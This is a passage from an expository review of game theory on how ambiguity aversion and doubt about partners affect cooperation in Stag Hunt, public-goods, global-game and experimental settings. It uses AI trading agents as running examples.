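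Kilka and Weber's estimates from people's choices in financial markets, which Eichberger and Kelsey quote in their 2007 paper, suggest what realistic values might imply. The average d was 0.52, with half of that weight on the worst outcome, so da and d(1 - a) both equal 0.26. With these values, both equilibria survive in the joint run. In Skyrms's version of the Stag Hunt, which has a threshold of 0.75, mutual Stag just fails because it requires da to be at most 0.25. But these figures describe people making investment decisions, and d is likely to vary with the situation. Eichberger and Kelsey expect it to be higher when players first meet and to fall as they become familiar with each other.

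Where both equilibria survive, pessimism can still make the cooperative one harder to reach. Suppose an agent forecasts that its partner will play Stag with probability q. The agent acts as if this probability were (1 - d)q + d(1 - a). With no ambiguity, it cooperates once q reaches 0.4. With d = 0.5, it needs q to reach 0.55 if a = 0.75 and 0.8 if a = 1, but only 0.3 if a = 0.5, because giving equal weight to the best and worst cases favours Stag when it is risk-dominant.

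One very cautious agent is enough to prevent cooperation. If the retailer's agent has a da of 0.72, it plays Hare whatever it forecasts. Even if the manufacturer's agent has no doubts, it correctly forecasts this choice and also plays Hare. Only an optimistic agent would do otherwise. For example, with d = 0.8 and a = 0.3, the manufacturer's agent would reserve its production line despite forecasting that the retailer would stay away, and would get nothing.

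Eichberger and colleagues suspect that players gain confidence as they observe each other. This would help preserve existing cooperation, but it might not restore cooperation that has broken down. Suppose two agents start with da = 0.72 and settle on Hare, and after many rounds their d falls to 0.1. Mutual Stag is possible again, but each agent has learned to forecast Hare, and Hare is the best response to that forecast. The agents would need some other reason to change their forecasts.

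### When others' cooperation makes one's own worth more

The Stag Hunt is a game of strategic complements, in which more cooperation by others makes one's own more worthwhile. Eichberger and Kelsey prove that in such games, if one player becomes more pessimistic and nothing else about the players' ambiguity or attitudes changes, the actions in the highest and lowest equilibria fall or stay the same. The proof assumes that each player chooses from a finite list of actions ordered from low to high. It also assumes that higher actions by others never hurt a player and increase the player's gain from choosing a higher action, and that a player cares only about some single total of the others' actions, such as the hours they work.

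A second result concerns games with several ordinary equilibria. It does not need the condition about totals, but it requires a unique best response both when everyone else chooses the highest action and when everyone else chooses the lowest. If players perceive enough ambiguity and are pessimistic enough, only one equilibrium remains, and it is no higher than the lowest ordinary one. If they are optimistic enough instead, the remaining equilibrium is no lower than the highest ordinary one. As d rises, players respond less to their forecasts, so they can no longer sustain several equilibria, and their attitude to ambiguity determines which one remains.

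Eichberger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to peace negotiations. Two parties to a conflict each choose an effort level from 0 to 1. If both make full effort, they achieve peace, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise each gets a small benefit that grows with the square of their combined effort. Suppose this benefit is 0.1 when only one party makes full effort, and full effort lowers a party's payoff by 0.5. A party then gets 0.5 if both make full effort, but -0.4 if it does so alone. With these numbers, peace is an equilibrium only if da is at most 0.5, and continued conflict only if d(1 - a) is at most 0.5. If full effort lowered the payoff by less than 0.1, it would be best whatever the other party did, and pessimism would make no difference.

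The same limits apply to teamwork in which the least diligent member determines the result. In the 2007 paper, Eichberger and Kelsey analyse a game in which two people each choose an effort between 110 and 170. Each receives the lower of the two efforts, minus a cost of k per unit of their own effort. A choice between the lowest and highest effort is a Stag Hunt with a threshold p* equal to k. Pessimistic players therefore settle on the lowest effort when da is above 1 - k, and optimistic players settle on the highest when d(1 - a) is above k. With Kilka and Weber's average estimates, the only equilibrium is the highest effort when k is 0.1 and the lowest when k is 0.9. Without ambiguity, any common level of effort would be an equilibrium for either value of k.

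### When players choose to be ambiguous

In these games, players perceive ambiguity whether or not their partner wants them to. *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass, 2013) instead studies games in which players can create ambiguity deliberately. In an Ellsberg game, a player can base its action on a draw from an urn like Ellsberg's. Everyone knows the range of possible odds, but nobody knows the exact odds, including the player who chose the urn. All players are ambiguity-averse and judge their options by maxmin.

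Ambiguity-averse players may still benefit from basing their moves on urns with unknown odds. Sass discusses a peace negotiation in which the only ordinary equilibrium is war, but ambiguous strategies allow another equilibrium that leads to peace. The urns don't change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player's best move there doesn't depend on beliefs about the partner.

For the Stag Hunt, Sass uses payoffs of 2 for hunting stag together, 1 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Mutual Stag and mutual Hare remain equilibria. In other equilibria, each player uses an urn whose probability of Stag ranges from one half to some higher number. If the partner's lowest probability of Stag is exactly one half, a maxmin player expects at least 1 from either action and is willing to use any urn. In the joint run, the same calculation gives urns with a lowest probability of 0.4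 and a guaranteed payoff of 4.

Sass concludes that players with access to such urns favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium over the risk-dominant one, but the result doesn't support this. With these payoffs the threshold is exactly one half, so neither equilibrium is strictly risk-dominant, and mutual Hare remains an equilibrium in any case. The ambiguous equilibria guarantee each player only what it could get by hunting hare. They are also fragile, because a player indifferent between all its options has no particular reason to choose an urn that keeps its partner indifferent too.

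The comparison with Eichberger and Kelsey's model still helps show that aversion to ambiguity threatens cooperation only when players also doubt what their partners will do. Sass's players are maximally averse to ambiguity, yet mutual Stag always remains an equilibrium, because a player that simply chooses Stag leaves its partner in no doubt about what it will do. In terms of the earlier formula, a is 1 but d is 0.

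### When the safe action is the cooperative one

The same pessimism can increase cooperation in a different game. Suppose the retailer and the manufacturer share a warehouse that must pass an inspection to stay open. The warehouse is worth 6 to each company, and either can arrange the inspection at a cost of 2. Their agents can't coordinate in advance, so each must either contribute by booking an inspection or abstain and hope the other books one.

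| Own action | Partner contributes | Partner abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 4 | 4 |
| Abstain | 6 | 0 |

Without ambiguity, the game has two equilibria in pure strategies. In each, one agent contributes and the other abstains. Both contributing is not an equilibrium, since either agent would do better by skipping its inspection. But a maxmin agent that knows nothing about its partner contributes, because contributing guarantees a payoff of 4 and abstaining could yield 0. Two such agents therefore both contribute, although both would have refused the joint production run.

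In Eichberger and Kelsey's model, an agent that forecasts a contribution from its partner values abstaining at 6(1 - da), so it prefers to contribute when da is above 1/3. An agent that forecasts no contribution prefers to contribute unless d(1 - a) is above 2/3, which is impossible when da is above 1/3. So if da is above 1/3 for both agents, the only equilibrium is for both to contribute. With a da of 0.65, the same two agents would play Hare in the joint run and contribute in the warehouse game.

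In both games, ambiguity aversion favours the action with the better guaranteed payoff. In the Stag Hunt this is Hare, the uncooperative action, but in the warehouse game it is contributing. Raising *a* lowers an action's value in proportion to *d* and to the gap between the action's highest and lowest payoffs, so an action with a constant payoff loses nothing. The effect of caution on cooperation therefore depends on which action protects the player if its partner behaves badly.

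More cooperation can leave the group worse off. The agents receive 8 in total if both contribute, but 10 if only one does. A cautious agent may also contribute while a confident one abstains. If only the retailer's agent has a da above 1/3, it always contributes. The manufacturer's agent can predict this, abstain and receive 6.

The general result for complements has no simple counterpart in the warehouse game, which is a game of strategic substitutes, where cooperating becomes less worthwhile as others cooperate more. Eichberger and colleagues point out that in such games, if players benefit from each other's contributions, pessimism increases the contribution that each player considers best for a given forecast. But when one player contributes more, the other has a reason to contribute less, so the final effect depends on how strongly each player responds.

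Eichberger and colleagues also show that caution can affect two competing firms in opposite ways depending on whether they set quantities or prices. Suppose the firms choose quantities, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 0.1 to produce. Without ambiguity, each firm produces 0.3 and earns 0.09. If each instead gives half its weight to the possibility that its rival will flood the market and drive the price to zero, each cuts its output to about 0.267 and its profit rises to 0.098, close to the 0.101 that each could earn by colluding. Caution helps the firms at their customers' expense, and Eichberger and colleagues suggest it as a possible explanation for weak competition without evidence of collusion.

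If the firms set prices instead, each firm loses profit when its rival charges a low price. A firm that fears this lowers its own price, so pessimism makes competition fiercer. Suppose each firm's unit sales equal 4 plus its rival's price minus twice its own price, and each unit costs 1 to produce. Without ambiguity, both firms charge 2 and make a profit of 2. If each gives half its weight to the possibility that its rival will sell at cost, both charge about 1.86 and make a profit of about 1.84.

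### What players learn about one another

Players often base their forecasts on information about past behaviour, and someone may decide how detailed that information is. Koessler and Pahlke (2025) study this decision in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*. In their model, each player comes from a large population and receives a summary of how people in the other roles have behaved. The player then applies maxmin to all the patterns of behaviour that fit the summary. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which everyone is already responding this way to the summaries it produces. If the summaries are complete, the equilibria are the ordinary ones.

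Suppose a trading platform's records show that many manufacturers' agents have all cooperated in every joint production run. If the platform reports this exactly, a maxmin retailer's agent cooperates. It also cooperates if told only that manufacturers' agents cooperate at least half of the time. A still vaguer report, that they cooperate at least 30% of the time, is also true, but it leads the retailer's agent to play Hare because 30% is below the threshold.

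In a game with substitutes, vague information has the opposite effect. Suppose two people each contribute an amount between 0 and 1 to a shared project, at a cost of half that amount. Each values the project at the square root of their average contribution, which makes their contributions substitutes. With complete information, each contributes 0.25 in the symmetric equilibrium and gets a net benefit of 0.375. If they know nothing about each other, each prepares for the possibility that the other will give nothing, and contributes 0.5. Each then gets a net benefit of about 0.457, which is more than with complete information.

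If the project is instead worth the square of the average contribution, contributions are complements. With complete information, the two can sustain full contributions and get 0.5 each. With no information, neither contributes anything, because a person who contributes 1 alone gives up 0.5 and gains 0.25.

Koessler and Pahlke prove that this contrast holds for a whole class of projects in which players have equal costs and benefits and everyone receives the same kind of summary. With substitutes, a vaguer summary raises the average contribution or leaves it unchanged. With complements, it lowers the highest equilibrium contribution or leaves it unchanged. They note that this agrees with Eichberger and Kelsey's 2002 finding that greater ambiguity leads pessimistic players to contribute more in symmetric games with substitutes where players benefit from one another's contributions. Symmetry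 rules out cases like the warehouse game with one cautious and one confident agent.

Many projects combine the two patterns. The first contributions may achieve little, later ones a great deal, and the last ones little again. According to Koessler and Pahlke, vaguer summaries still raise contributions to such a project if contributing fully is worthwhile for a person even when nobody else contributes. Otherwise, a summary that is too vague can lead everyone to give up.

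Koessler and Pahlke also show that a summary can produce more volunteers than any ordinary equilibrium. In one of their examples, ten people would each gain 1 from a public good, and anyone who volunteers loses 1/3. Each volunteer fails half the time, and the good requires at least one success. In an ordinary equilibrium in pure strategies, only one person volunteers. A second volunteer would raise the chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4, so that person would gain 1/4 but lose 1/3. The group would do best with four volunteers.

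Now suppose people learn only whether there is at least one volunteer. Each of the four volunteers knows the report would be true even if the other three did nothing, which is the worst case. In that case, volunteering raises the chance of success from 0 to 1/2, which is enough to justify it, so all four continue. The other six know somebody else is volunteering, but in their worst case there is exactly one volunteer, and they have no reason to become the second. Four people therefore volunteer in equilibrium, and the total net benefit is about 8.0 instead of 4.7.

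This method depends on strong pessimism. For a different kind of feedback, in which the four volunteers learn nothing about one another, Koessler and Pahlke calculate that each must give the worst case a weight of at least 13/21, or about 0.62. The method also depends on what people can learn from their own results. If the volunteers noticed that the project succeeded 15 times out of 16, they could infer that they were not alone. Koessler and Pahlke acknowledge that their summaries generally withhold such evidence, and that people who played repeatedly would have it.

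Some cautious behaviour can persist even when agents see their own results. An agent that contributes in the warehouse game receives 4 whether or not its partner contributes, so its earnings never show that it could have saved the cost of contributing. An agent that plays Hare also receives 4 every time, so its earnings never show whether its partner was willing to cooperate.

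## How much doubt about partner types makes cooperation unravel?

In the models above, each agent knows what its partner would earn from every outcome and doubts only what the partner will do. But the retailer's agent cannot see what the manufacturer earns from ordinary business, and a manufacturer with a full order book may have no use for a joint run. A small chance of meeting such a partner can greatly reduce cooperation, because even willing partners have to allow for the chance that the other side is unwilling.

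### A few partners who would never cooperate

*Stag Hunt with unknown outside options* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zhao, 2020) studies a Stag Hunt in which each player knows its own Hare payoff but not its partner's. The players know the distribution from which both payoffs are drawn, so they face risk but no ambiguity. Only a small proportion of players earn more from Hare than from mutual Stag. Yet for a wide family of distributions, when players meet only once, the only equilibrium outcome is that everyone plays Hare.

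For example, suppose c = 10, s = 0, and each agent's h is equally likely to be anything from 0 to M. If a partner plays Stag with probability P, Stag is worth 10P, so an agent plays Stag only if its own h is no higher than 10P.

When M is 12, one agent in six has an h above 10 and prefers Hare whatever its partner does. If all the others were willing to play Stag, P would be 10/12 and Stag would be worth 8.33. Agents with an h between 8.33 and 10 would then do better with Hare. Once they switch, 69% of agents are still willing to play Stag, and Stag is worth 6.94. More agents then switch to Hare, and the process continues.

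| Round of reasoning | Highest h at which an agent plays Stag | Agents playing Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 83% |
| 1 | 8.33 | 69% |
| 2 | 6.94 | 58% |
| 3 | 5.79 | 48% |
| 4 | 4.82 | 40% |
| 5 | 4.02 | 33% |
| 6 | 3.35 | 28% |

Each round multiplies the cutoff by 10/12, so it falls towards zero. The retailer's agent, whose h is 4, drops out in the sixth round, although it would have cooperated with a partner that was 83% likely to do the same.

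If M is 9, no agent prefers Hare outright, because every Hare payoff is below the 10 that each agent gets when everyone plays Stag. Universal Stag is therefore an equilibrium. Universal Hare is also an equilibrium, but it is fragile. If only the agents with an h of up to 1 played Stag, Stag would be worth 1.11, so agents with an h of up to 1.11 would play it next. The cutoff would grow by a ninth each round until everyone played Stag.

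The outcome changes at M = 10, so a very small group of unwilling agents can make cooperation unravel. At M = 10.1, only 1% of agents prefer Hare outright, and the cutoff still goes to zero. But the cutoff takes 70 rounds of reasoning to fall by half. Agents that think only a few steps ahead would behave almost the same as at M = 10, so the equilibrium may be a poor guide to what they do.

The unwilling agents also can't destroy cooperation by themselves. Suppose that one agent in six has an h above 10 and all the others have an h of 4. Stag is worth 8.33 if those others play it, so they all do. Cooperation unravels in the table because there are agents with values of h at every level in between, so each group that drops out gives the next a reason to follow. If F(k) is the proportion of agents whose h is at most k, cooperation disappears when 10F(k) is less than k for every k above zero.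 The retailer's agent therefore needs to know how many partners are only just willing to cooperate, as well as how many are hostile.

Jelnov and colleagues also consider players who gain a little by defecting on a cooperator. Their example is an arms race, in which a country that builds a new weapon is better off if its rival does not. Suppose this adds 1.5 to Hare's payoff whenever the partner plays Stag. An agent then plays Stag only if its h is at most 8.5P. With M = 9, the cutoff starts at 8.5 and is multiplied by 8.5/9 each round, so cooperation unravels, although it was safe at the same M without the added payoff.

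### When agents do not know the distribution

Now suppose the agents don't know whether M is 9 or 12 and assign no probability to either value. If partners play Stag whenever their h is at most k, the proportion who play Stag is k/9 or k/12. A maxmin agent uses the lower figure, k/12. If every agent reasons this way and expects the others to do the same, the cutoff falls to zero in the steps shown in the table.

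Cooperation unravels even if M is really 9, in which case no agent is unwilling to cooperate and all would gain if everyone played Stag. The two possibilities differ only in how high Hare payoffs can go, so doubt about the upper tail of the distribution is enough to prevent cooperation.

Agents that maximise expected payoff can also fail to cooperate here, but they need stronger grounds for doubt. Suppose that every agent with an h of 9 or less gives M = 9 a probability of 80%. (An agent with a higher h knows that M is 12.) If all these agents play Stag, each expects its partner to play Stag with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 9/12 = 0.95. Stag is then worth 9.5, so none of them gains by switching. Cooperation survives as long as they give M = 9 a probability of at least 60%. If they give it only 50%, cooperation unravels even though they are not averse to ambiguity.

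The earlier model with known payoffs fixed the amount of doubt in advance. With private payoffs, each agent's doubt makes it less willing to cooperate, which gives its partner more reason to doubt.

### A chance of meeting again

Some cooperation returns if the players may meet a second time. Jelnov and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which agents with a low h play Stag at the first meeting, while the rest play Hare. Playing Stag reveals that an agent's h is low, so a partner that played Hare can safely switch to Stag at the second meeting, and does so unless its own h is above 10. If both played Hare at the first meeting, both play it again.

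Playing Stag early can therefore be worthwhile even if it brings nothing at the first meeting, because it can persuade a hesitant partner to cooperate at the second. With M = 12 and a 90% chance of a second meeting, their formula gives a first-meeting cutoff of about 5.3, so 44% of agents play Stag at the first meeting, compared with none when there is only one meeting. With M = 10.1, even a 10% chance of a second meeting leads 71% of agents to play Stag at the first.

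Universal Hare remains an equilibrium in both cases. The players also know the distribution of Hare payoffs, so they can work out how likely a hesitant partner is to switch to Stag. A maxmin agent that could not rule out a population in which most partners are unwilling would expect less from the investment.

### News of uncertain quality

Agents often have different evidence about their prospects, such as different forecasts of demand. Economists call a coordination game a global game when each player sees only a private, noisy signal of the payoffs. In *Strategic ambiguity in global games*, Ui (2025) studies maxmin players who don't know how noisy their signals are. He shows that doubt about the payoffs creates doubt about what other players will do.

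In his introductory example, many people decide whether to invest in a project. An investor gets 2 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and anyone who stays out gets 0. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and the project succeeds only if they are good and more than two-thirds of the people invest. With no further information, there are equilibria in which nobody invests and in which everyone does, since each person expects 0.5 × 2 - 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from investing if everyone else invests.

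Each person now receives a private signal that is correct with probability p, and knows only that p is between 1/2 and 1. Someone with a bad signal stays out because in the worst case p = 1 and conditions are certainly bad. For someone with a good signal, the worst case is p = 1/2, because half of the others then have bad signals and stay out, and the project fails. People with good signals therefore stay out too, and nobody invests.

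Each player in effect treats bad news as reliable and good news as worthless. No single value of p would justify both. If everyone knew that p was 1/2, they would ignore their signals, and universal investment would still be an equilibrium.

Investment can collapse even when players know roughly what p is. Suppose it is between 0.6 and 0.8. If players knew it was 0.6, everyone could invest, because even someone with a bad signal would expect a payoff of 0.4 × 2 - 0.6 = 0.2. If they knew it was 0.8, those with good signals could invest, since 80% of players would have a good signal in good conditions. When they don't know which value is right, the worst case is 0.8 for players with bad signals and 0.6 for those with good signals, so nobody invests, even though investment would be possible if either value were known.

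Ui then compares ambiguous signals with signals that players know to be poor. In his main example, investing pays θ + l - 1, where θ measures economic conditions and l is the proportion of others who invest. Staying out pays 0. Suppose that θ has a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.5. If half of the others invest, investing yields 0.05 on average. Investing is therefore the action a player would choose in advance if it had no idea what the others would do, much like the risk-dominant action in a Stag Hunt.

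Each player's signal equals θ plus noise, and a player invests if its signal is above a cutoff. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its noise. Solving Ui's equations for these numbers gives three cutoffs.

| What players know about precision | Invest if the signal is above |
|---|---|
| It is 2 | 0.36 |
| It is 1.1 | 0.15 |
| It is between 1.1 and 10 | 0.48 |

When players know that their signals are poor, they rely more on their prior expectations, which here favour investing. The cutoff signal above which they invest falls, so more of them invest. When they don't know the precision, they evaluate investing at whichever precision gives it the lowest expected payoff. Staying out yields 0 at every precision, so ambiguity doesn't make it less attractive. Ui proves that if one action has a constant payoff, the highest equilibrium cutoff under ambiguity equals the highest cutoff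 at any of the precisions the players consider possible, so more ambiguity can only favour the safe action.

If the mean of θ is below one half, the safe action is also the better choice when half the population is willing to invest. Poor signals and ambiguous signals then both discourage investment, but several equilibria remain when players know that their signals are poor enough, including some with a lot of investment. Sufficiently ambiguous signals leave only one equilibrium, in which very few people invest.

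For the retailer's agent, evidence of unknown reliability may therefore be worse than evidence it knows to be weak. When agents know a rating system's error rate, even a high one, they can weigh its ratings against what they already believed. An agent that reasons by worst cases and doesn't know the error rate will believe every bad rating and distrust every good one.

These are maxmin players, the most cautious Ui could have chosen. He expects weaker effects for players who are less averse to ambiguity, but leaves that case to future research.

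### Creditors and speculators

Ui applies the result to two kinds of financial crisis. In the first, creditors decide whether to renew a loan to a project. A creditor who renews gets 1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. A creditor who pulls out gets collateral worth, say, 0.7. The project succeeds if the proportion of creditors who pull out is smaller than the project's strength, θ.

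If creditors know how precise their information is, the project succeeds whenever its strength is above 0.7, whatever that precision is. If the standard deviation of the noise in their information is 0.5, but they think it could be anything from 0.5 to 1, the project needs a strength of about 0.80 by Ui's formula. Projects between 0.7 and 0.8 fail only because the creditors don't know how precise their information is.

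If the collateral is worth more than half of the full repayment, as it is here, a crisis becomes more likely when the creditors fear that their information may be very imprecise. If it is worth less than half, a crisis becomes more likely when they believe that their information may be very precise.

In a currency crisis, speculators decide whether to attack a currency by selling it short. The attack succeeds only if enough of them take part, and if it fails, those who took part lose their transaction costs. The safe action here is to leave the currency alone, so news of ambiguous quality makes a crisis less likely, while news that speculators know to be of low quality makes it more likely.

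Ui suggests that this may have helped Thailand before the baht collapsed in July 1997. The central bank had spent much of its foreign reserves defending the currency and had hidden the loss, so speculators could not judge how weak its position was. His model implies that the baht would have fallen earlier if they had known. The episode is weak evidence for the model, though, because two months before the collapse the central bank also ordered commercial banks to stop lending to non-residents, which made it harder for foreign speculators to attack.

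The speculators are playing a Stag Hunt among themselves, and their failure to coordinate protects everyone who depends on the currency, whereas the creditors' failure ruins a sound project. Ambiguity leads both groups to choose the constant payoff, which is good or bad for society depending on what they would have achieved together. By the same logic, AI agents that doubted one another would hesitate to join a harmful scheme that needed many participants.

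### Confident agents with doubtful partners

One agent's doubt can also change the behaviour of another agent that has no doubt. *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) provides a general framework for games in which players have belief sets, receive private information and apply maxmin. One of its examples can be restated with two firms that each choose technology A or B. The first firm only wants to match the second. The second firm gets 0 from B, and from A it gets 1, or −2 if there is a hidden fault. Both firms know that the chance of a fault is 1%, so the second firm's expected payoff from A is 0.97, and both choose A.

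Suppose now that the second firm sees a light that is either green or blue. The two colours are equally likely if there is a fault, but nobody knows how often each appears if there isn't. The second firm sees green. Green might almost never appear without a fault, in which case there is almost certainly a fault now. The firm had put the probability of a fault at exactly 1%, but now it can only place it between 0.5% and 100%, so it chooses B. A blue light would have had the same effect. The first firm still puts the probability at exactly 1%, but it must also choose B to match.

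The second firm reaches this result because it updates every probability in its belief set and keeps them all. Kajii and Ui also consider a rule that keeps only the probabilities under which the observed signal was most likely. Under that rule, the firm would put the chance of a fault at 0.5% and stay with A. In another of their examples, the choice of rule determines whether the risk-dominant action is the only one players use in equilibrium. Predicting how cautious agents will behave therefore requires knowing how they revise their beliefs as well as how they choose.

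*Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2020) builds a general framework on a less extreme rule called smooth ambiguity aversion. An agent that follows this rule assigns probabilities to the different beliefs it might hold, but it dislikes having its expected payoff depend on which belief is right. It calculates an action's expected payoff under each belief, applies a function that gives extra weight to low values, and averages the results.

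In the joint production run, for example, Stag has an expected payoff of 9 or 3, depending on which objective the manufacturer gave its agent. Suppose the retailer's agent considers the two equally likely and uses the function -e^(-kx), where a higher k means more aversion to ambiguity. Stag is worth 4.29 to the agent at k = 0.5 and 3.69 at k = 1. Since Hare is worth 4, the agent cooperates at k = 0.5 but not at k = 1. As k rises without limit, the rule approaches maxmin.

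This framework makes it possible to vary players' aversion to ambiguity while holding their information fixed. Hanany and colleagues find that, when beliefs stay the same, greater aversion can add equilibria, remove them or replace them with others.

In their main example, ambiguity leads to cooperation. Two small countries are negotiating, and peace would give 5 to one and 4 to the other. If the talks fail, a large country will punish one of them, leaving it with 0 while the other gets 10. When the countries know the odds of being punished, their expected payoffs from failure add up to 10. Peace gives them only 9 in total, so at least one prefers failure. But if each country's chance of punishment might be either 10% or 90%, and both are very ambiguity-averse, each values failure at little more than 1 and prefers peace. Cooperation is the less exposed action here, as it was when the retailer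 and the manufacturer shared a warehouse.

### Confidence in a partner's altruism

A player may also not know how much its partner cares about others. In the September working paper *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player adds some fraction of its partner's payoff to its own. This fraction is the player's altruism, and only that player knows it.

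Altruism can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Suppose that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets -2. If a player adds half of its partner's payoff to its own, mutual cooperation is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to it, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2 - 1 = 1, cooperating with a defector is worth -2 + 1 = -1, and mutual defection is worth 0. This player wants to cooperate if its partner is at least two-thirds likely to do so.

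If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, Hashidate shows that a player cooperates when its altruism is at least

[fear + q(greed - fear)] / [T - P - q(greed - fear)]

where T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator and P the payoff from mutual defection. Greed and fear are Clifton's two motives for defecting. If fear is larger than greed, a higher q lowers the altruism that a player needs, so players who expect cooperation are readier to cooperate themselves. In the example, greed is 2 - 1 = 1 and fear is 0 - (-2) = 2. If altruism is equally likely to be anything from 1/3 to 1, there are two equilibria, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does.

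This population contains no selfish players. If 10% of players had no altruism at all, the same formula would put cooperation at no more than 70% in equilibrium, because for each selfish player, roughly two of the less altruistic players would stop cooperating too. If 20% were selfish, the maximum would be 40%, and once a third were selfish, nobody would cooperate.

Hashidate then asks how much a player must trust its belief about the partner's altruism. He uses multiplier preferences, in which a lower θ means less confidence in that belief. His numerical example uses different payoffs: 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 10 for cheating and 0 for being cheated. Altruism is equally likely to be anything from 0.11 to 1. A player that thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect needs an altruism of at least 0.43 to cooperate. The table shows the proportion of partners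 the player believes are that altruistic.

| Confidence θ | Believed proportion of sufficiently altruistic partners |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.643 |
| 20 | 0.570 |
| 5 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 0.012 |

Hashidate's condition for cooperation is that this proportion is at least one half. The condition fails when θ is below about 10.28. He concludes that lack of confidence alone can make cooperation collapse, even if the best guess is correct and favours cooperation.

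The calculation does not establish this for the Stag Hunt. Greed is 5 and fear is 1 in these payoffs, and Hashidate states his first result on confidence only for games where greed is at least as large as fear. In such games, his formula implies that a player needs less altruism to cooperate when it expects less cooperation. With these payoffs, a player whose altruism is 0.3 would defect against a partner sure to cooperate but cooperate with one sure to defect, because cooperating would give the defector 10. Pessimism about the partner should therefore make this player more willing to cooperate.

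The method also departs from multiplier preferences as Strzalecki defines them, which shift a player's beliefs towards low payoffs. Hashidate's player shifts its beliefs towards low values of an index that rises steadily with the partner's altruism. The two shifts differ because a partner's altruism affects the player's payoff only by determining whether the partner cooperates, so a shift based on payoffs would treat all cooperating partners alike. 10.28 is the point at which a player stops believing that most partners are altruistic enough, which is not necessarily the point at which it defects.

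This example instead uses ordinary multiplier preferences and the game with payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and -2, in which fear is larger than greed. As before, 10% of partners are selfish, the altruism of the rest is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, and every player's best guess is correct. If players have complete confidence in that guess, up to 70% of them cooperate in equilibrium. That maximum falls to about 54% at θ = 10. When θ is below about 3.2, nobody cooperates, although 90% of players would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat one.

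## Do people play safe for this reason?

Experiments with people can test whether ambiguity leads anyone to choose Hare, but they have to rule out risk aversion and plain pessimism about others. In the joint production run, a person who expects only three partners in ten to cooperate already has enough reason to play Hare. If she expects six in ten, she might still play Hare because risk aversion raises her threshold above 0.6, or because of ambiguity aversion, which means she distrusts her estimate and acts as if the figure were below 0.4.

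### A safe option in a coordination game

Kelsey and le Roux (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, gave 80 students in Delhi and Exeter a game in which two players want to match each other's choices but prefer different matches. One player chooses Top or Bottom. The other chooses Left, Middle or a safe option, Right, and receives these payoffs:

| Own action | Partner plays Top | Partner plays Bottom |
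|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 300 |
| Middle | 100 | 0 |
| Right | x | x |

The students played six rounds without feedback, with x between 60 and 260. Right is not part of any ordinary equilibrium at the values they faced. When x is above 100, for example, Right is always better than Middle. A partner who realises this will play Bottom, and Left then pays 300. In Eichberger and Kelsey's model, by contrast, a fully pessimistic player chooses Right once x exceeds 300(1 - d).

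When x was 60, 30% chose Right, rising to 73% at 120 and 98% at 260. Kelsey and le Roux take this as evidence of ambiguity aversion, but expected payoffs and modest risk aversion explain most of the choices more simply. The partners split about evenly between Top and Bottom, so Left was worth about 150 on average. A player who guessed this correctly and cared only about expected payoff would have chosen Right in the four rounds where x was 170 or more. At 120, modest risk aversion is enough to favor Right. Someone who values money at its square root gets a utility of 10.95 from a sure 120 and only 8.66 from an even chance of 300.

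The choices at 60 are harder to explain, by ambiguity aversion or anything else, because a player who chose Left one time in four and Middle otherwise could expect 75 whatever the partner did. This was the last round, and Kelsey and le Roux suspect that some students had got used to choosing Right. They also acknowledge that players who think only one or two steps ahead could produce similar results. To rule out risk aversion, they suggest telling players they face a computer that plays Top and Bottom as often as the human partners did.

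Between the games, the same students bet on Ellsberg's three-colour urn. When all colours paid 100, 48% showed Ellsberg's pattern of choices. But few would pay to avoid the unknown colours. Of the 57 who bet on red when it paid 100, 29 switched to an unknown colour when red paid 95. The correlation between choosing red and choosing Right was close to zero. Kelsey and le Roux conclude that a person's attitude to ambiguity varies with the context. The low correlation would also make sense if choosing Right had little to do with ambiguity.

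### Opposite effects in different games

In a later experiment, Kelsey and le Roux tested Eichberger and Kelsey's prediction that ambiguity has opposite effects under strategic complements and substitutes. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kelsey and le Roux found these opposite effects, and that ambiguity mattered more in their games than in individual decisions. However, the opposite effects alone can't establish the players' motive, because any player who wants a steady payoff, for whatever reason, will tend to cooperate less in a Stag Hunt and more in a game like the shared warehouse.

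Kelsey and le Roux describe an experiment by Di Mauro and Castro that had a better control for risk aversion. People played a public goods game with substitutes, knowing that their partner was a computer program, so they had no reason to be generous to it. They contributed more under ambiguity than under risk, but those who faced ambiguity may simply have expected the program to contribute less.

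### Partners from another culture

Another way to create ambiguity is to change the partner. Peryman and Kelsey (2021), in *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, seated British and East Asian students at the University of Exeter on different sides of a room, so that they could see what kind of partner they had. Some played with a partner from their own culture and others with one from the other. The Stag Hunt paid 60 units for mutual Stag, 40 for Hare and 0 for Stag alone, with each unit worth 5 pence, so the threshold for choosing Stag is a two-thirds chance that the partner does too.

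British students chose Hare more often with East Asian partners than with British ones, as the theory predicts if a less familiar partner is more ambiguous. Peryman and Kelsey used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction in advance. The partner's culture made no significant difference to the East Asian students' choices.

The students also played a bargaining game in which two players each demanded 10, 15, 25 or 30 units out of 40. Both got what they demanded if the total was no more than 40, and otherwise neither got anything. A demand of 10 was therefore always met, so a player who fears the worst should demand less from an unfamiliar partner, but the British students demanded more.

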